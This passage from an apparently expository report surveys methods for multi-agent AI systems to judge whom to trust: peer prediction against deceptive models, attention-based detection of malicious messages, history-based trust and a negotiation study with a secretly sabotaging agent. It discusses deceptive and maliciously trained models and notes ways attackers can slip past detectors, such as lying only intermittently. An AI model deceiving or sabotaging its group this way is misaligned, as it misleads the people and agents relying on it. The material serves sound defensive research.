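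The method assumes that each message describes a separate observation. If B and C both read the log and each sent A the factor of 36, A would count the same evidence twice and reach 0.99 instead of 0.80. An identifier on each piece of evidence would let A notice the duplicate. CRT already attaches a record of origin and a digital fingerprint of the content to every claim.

A likelihood is also the sender's interpretation of the evidence. If E misread the log, the factor of 36 is wrong, and if E is lying, it can send any factor. If E sends the log itself, A can check E's reading, although this takes more data and processing. A's check can catch an individual slip, but if A and E are copies of one model, it won't catch an error they share.

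### Rewarding reports that help predict others

Some questions have no outcome that anyone will ever check. For such questions, economists have developed peer prediction, a family of payment rules in which an agent's reward depends on how its report relates to other reports.

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) has each participant give an answer and predict how common each answer will be. An answer scores higher if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted, and participants earn separate points for accurate predictions. The reasoning is that holding a view is evidence that others hold it too, so people who don't hold it tend to underestimate how common it is.

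Suppose E is the only one of five agents to answer "intruder", and everyone predicted that 5 percent would. The actual share is 20 percent, so E's answer scores log₂(0.20/0.05), or 2 bits, and the other four each lose 0.25 bits. E would score the same 2 bits for inventing an intruder, because E's own answer is the entire 20 percent. Prelec's proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a group so large that one answer hardly changes the shares.

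Radanovic and Faltings's version uses divergence, but it compares agents that give the same answer. Two such participants lose points if they make very different predictions about everyone else's answers, because people with the same information should make similar predictions. This part of the score does not penalize participants for giving a different answer from a peer.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. A separate and possibly much weaker model, the expert, predicts one agent's answer twice, once without help and once after reading another agent's answer. The second agent's reward is the improvement:

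reward = log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The source is the agent that receives the reward, and the target is the agent whose answer the expert predicts. Every agent takes both roles with every other agent.

This solves the earlier problem in which agents with intruder detectors all reported "no intruder" to match each other. In that example, when E's detector signals an intruder, the chance that a given peer's detector has also signalled one rises from 14 to 36 percent. If the others are honest and the expert knows these probabilities, E's expected reward is then 0.21 bits for reporting the signal and −0.11 bits for hiding it. If every agent always said "no intruder", no answer would help predict another, so they would all earn nothing.

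A lone witness can receive a negative reward for an honest report on a particular question. If E reports an intruder and the peer reports none, E's reward is −0.42 bits, while an agent that agreed with that peer would have received 0.06 bits. Honest reporting is the better strategy on average, but a system that quarantined agents after one bad score would remove E.

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters, using questions from 85 subject areas. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the model judging them, having the smaller model judge the answers directly was worse than guessing. Peer prediction still distinguished honest models from deceptive ones when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold. In a training experiment, rewards supplied by an expert with 135 million parameters restored most of the truthfulness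 that a model with 8 billion parameters had lost through malicious training.

The guarantee of honesty depends on agents sharing a prior. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and prove a weaker result for agents whose priors vary within limits, provided there are enough participants and experts. The group sizes given by their formula can be very large. For example, if the constants that limit the variation add up to 2 and there are four possible answers, about 1,500 participants and as many experts are enough to ensure, with 95 percent probability, that no agent expects to gain more than 0.1 by lying. Smaller groups may also work, but the proof doesn't cover them.

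Peer prediction also rewards agents for reporting what they believe, whether or not their beliefs are true. If five copies of a model misread evidence in the same way, each copy's answer predicts the others' answers very well, and all five earn high rewards.

### Signals that don't pass through the messages

Yemini and colleagues build on work in which robots that communicate by radio measure how strongly a transmission arrives from each direction. Two messages from the same transmitter produce very similar patterns, so the robots can detect one device posing as ten robots, whatever its messages contain.

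Each measurement is a number between 0 and 1, and a number above 0.5 suggests a legitimate sender. Single measurements are unreliable, so Yemini and colleagues have the robots collect them for a while before exchanging any values. Each robot then averages its value only with neighbours it has classified as trustworthy. If each measurement is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 25 independent measurements is wrong about 15 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 is wrong about 2 percent of the time.

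Because attackers can't outvote these measurements, the usual limits on their number no longer apply. Without the measurements, agreement is guaranteed only if there are fewer malicious agents than half the network's connectivity, which is the number of separate routes between any two agents. *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023), a survey of such methods, reports that robots can recover agreement however many agents are malicious.

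The initial waiting period reduces the attackers' influence exponentially but delays the decision. The method in *The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus (Extended Version)* needs no waiting period, although the best value of its confidence parameter depends on how reliable the measurements are.

An attacker that misbehaves only sometimes is harder to catch. If its measurements average 0.2 when it attacks and 0.8 when it doesn't, and it attacks in 30 percent of its messages, the overall average is 0.62, which looks legitimate. *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions (Extended Version)* shows that a threshold that changes over time can detect such agents when a constant threshold can't.

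Radio patterns can expose a false identity but not a false belief, because a real robot with a broken sensor still sends a normal signal. Software agents in a data centre have no radio patterns, so their designers would need substitutes such as signed records of which model and code produced a message. Such a record could assure A that nobody had tampered with E, but A would still not know whether E had read the log correctly.

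### Having a model judge messages and histories

A trust system can also examine what a peer wrote. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, looked for signs of bad messages in a language model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of its input. Their method, A-Trust, works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the message together with the task and earlier messages.
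2. The system records how much attention each of the model's 32 attention heads pays to the message, averaged over all layers.
3. Six simple classifiers use these 32 numbers to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.

The model that reads the messages can differ from the models that write them. In tests with four kinds of attack, A-Trust caught 77 to 90 percent of malicious messages, while GPT-4o caught 50 to 68 percent when asked to rate the messages. A-Trust also flagged 7 to 10 percent of messages in attack-free discussions that had reached the right answer. In a group answering physics questions, an attack designed to make the agents refuse to answer succeeded 95 percent of the time without A-Trust and 24 percent with it. When there was no attack, filtering raised the error rate by up to 4.1 percentage points.

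A-Trust is weakest on factual accuracy, which matters most to A. On its training dataset, the classifier for false statements caught 91 percent of them but also flagged 33 percent of sound messages. The classifier for irrelevant messages caught 99 percent of them and flagged only 2 percent of sound messages. When a factual score is uncertain, the system therefore has another model check the claim with a web search. A web search could settle a question about physics but not one about a company's private server log.

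He and colleagues also used A-Trust to remove agents. The system excluded an agent if A-Trust flagged more than 80 percent of its messages over the last 20 questions. In their tests, this removed every attacker and no honest agent. But an attacker that lied in only half its messages would probably have had less than 50 percent of them flagged, too few for the system to exclude it. The researchers discuss attackers that know about the defence but didn't test any.

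In Epistemic Context Learning, a model judges its peers' history before it sees their latest messages. Zhou and colleagues separated the two steps because models that saw the history and the latest messages together hardly used the history. They trained small models with one reliable peer and one unreliable peer, then swapped the peers' behaviour in the final round. A model that relied on the history should have followed the previously reliable peer, which was now wrong, but accuracy barely changed in most cases because the models were judging the latest answers by how plausible they looked. When both peers were wrong, one model's accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 73 to 5 percent.

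In the two-step method, the model first reads five past rounds and writes a profile of each peer. It then receives the profiles, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. In the hardest test, three of four peers gave subtly wrong answers and one was always right. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.8 percent on 90 general-knowledge questions with this method and 84.4 percent without the history. Results for small models were mixed. On 40 difficult science questions, Qwen 3-8B scored 50 percent with the method and 52.5 percent alone, a difference of one question.

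The method lets a model recognise a single correct agent that would be outvoted if the model only compared current beliefs. However, every test included a reliable peer. The history, as Zhou and colleagues define it, also contains past answers without the correct solutions, so the model still has to judge who was right. Once models rely on the history, a trusted peer that starts giving wrong answers can do more damage. In a repeat of the swap test, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40 points.

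### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

Even an accurate trust score may not change what an agent does. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents negotiate 20 projects in a row. Each deal covered five issues, such as budget and location, and needed votes from four of the five agents. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. At least one possible deal always met the other four agents' minimum demands, so they could have outvoted the saboteur each time.

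After each game, the agents updated a trust score for every other agent. In the main setting, honest agents ranked the saboteur last in 82.5 to 100 percent of their assessments by the fifth game. With one of the three scoring methods, an adaptation of Jøsang and Ismail's formula, that share stayed above 89 percent throughout.

But showing agents these scores didn't significantly increase the number of deals. Agents also needed instructions on how to use the scores when they proposed and voted. With those instructions, groups running Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement 9 to 23 percentage points more often than groups without trust scores. The largest gain was from 45.5 to 68.5 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur slightly more accurately but gained much less.

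The scores themselves contributed, because the instructions didn't significantly change agreement when the researchers replaced the scores with random numbers. In another test, the researchers gave Grok agents the instructions along with scores that earlier groups had formed without them. Agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points in one of the two settings, so the earlier groups' scores had already shown which agents to distrust, but the groups had made little use of them.

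Many negotiations failed because one honest agent held out for a better offer and voted against an acceptable deal along with the saboteur. The honest agent usually knew who the saboteur was, but it recognised in only 0.8 percent of these cases that the saboteur's certain "no" made its own vote decisive. Agents also rejected acceptable offers more often when they distrusted the proposer, although a deal's value to them didn't depend on who proposed it.

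The saboteur's goals differed from the other agents' goals, so comparing their factual beliefs might never have exposed it. The study covers only one saboteur per group, and more capable models have since replaced the ones it used.

### Using divergence to decide what to check

Most of these methods require checks, which take time and money. Divergence between agents' beliefs can help determine what to check. Similarly, CRT keeps two closely matched claims instead of choosing one, and A-Trust searches the web when a factual score is uncertain.

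How much this helps depends on whether agents share errors. The table uses the two earlier groups of five agents, one with independent errors and one given trap questions that nearly every agent gets wrong.

| How the agents split | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, shared traps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0.1% | 11% |
| 4 to 1 | 1.5% | 9% |
| 3 to 2 | 20% | 18% |

A group whose agents make independent errors should check its close splits and can safely skip unanimous answers. With shared traps, close splits are still the best place to start, but a unanimous answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than one with a single dissenter. If the second group checked every question on which its agents disagreed, it would make 472 checks per 1,000 questions, and its error rate would fall from 11.3 to 5.9 percent, with all the remaining errors in unanimous answers.

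A group therefore also needs to check some questions at random, as the owner does in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*. Random checks also make the trust records fairer. If a group checked only disagreements, an agent that always went along with the majority would never have their shared mistakes counted against it.

In the server example, once someone had read E's log, the result would count for or against everyone who had reported a belief, including A.

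The table compares this use of divergence with the other methods.

| Method | Signal used | What must be available | Failure addressed | Failure left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked outcomes | Share of past claims that were correct | Someone who can rule on outcomes | Trusting agents merely because they agree | An agent that behaves well until one important lie |
| Proper scoring rules | Gap between stated probability and outcome | Outcomes and stated probabilities | Overconfidence, and copying others to look reliable | Exaggeration when only the top scorer benefits |
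| Shared evidence | Observations or their likelihoods | A way to send evidence and spot duplicates | Counting shared assumptions twice | Forged evidence and shared misreadings |
| Peer prediction | How well one report helps predict others | Several informed peers with similar priors, or a large and varied group | Conformity when nobody can check the answer | Errors that agents share |
| Outside signals | Radio patterns or signed records | A channel the attacker can't control | Sybil identities and malicious majorities | Honest mistakes |
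| A-Trust | A model's attention to a message | Labelled examples and access to a model's internals | Irrelevant, illogical or manipulative messages | Plausible false statements |
| Epistemic Context Learning | A model's reading of past answers | Past rounds and at least one reliable peer | Following persuasive but unreliable peers | A trusted peer that turns wrong |
| Divergence as a prompt to check | Distance between current beliefs | Time and money for checks | Spending checks on questions that need none | Unanimous errors |
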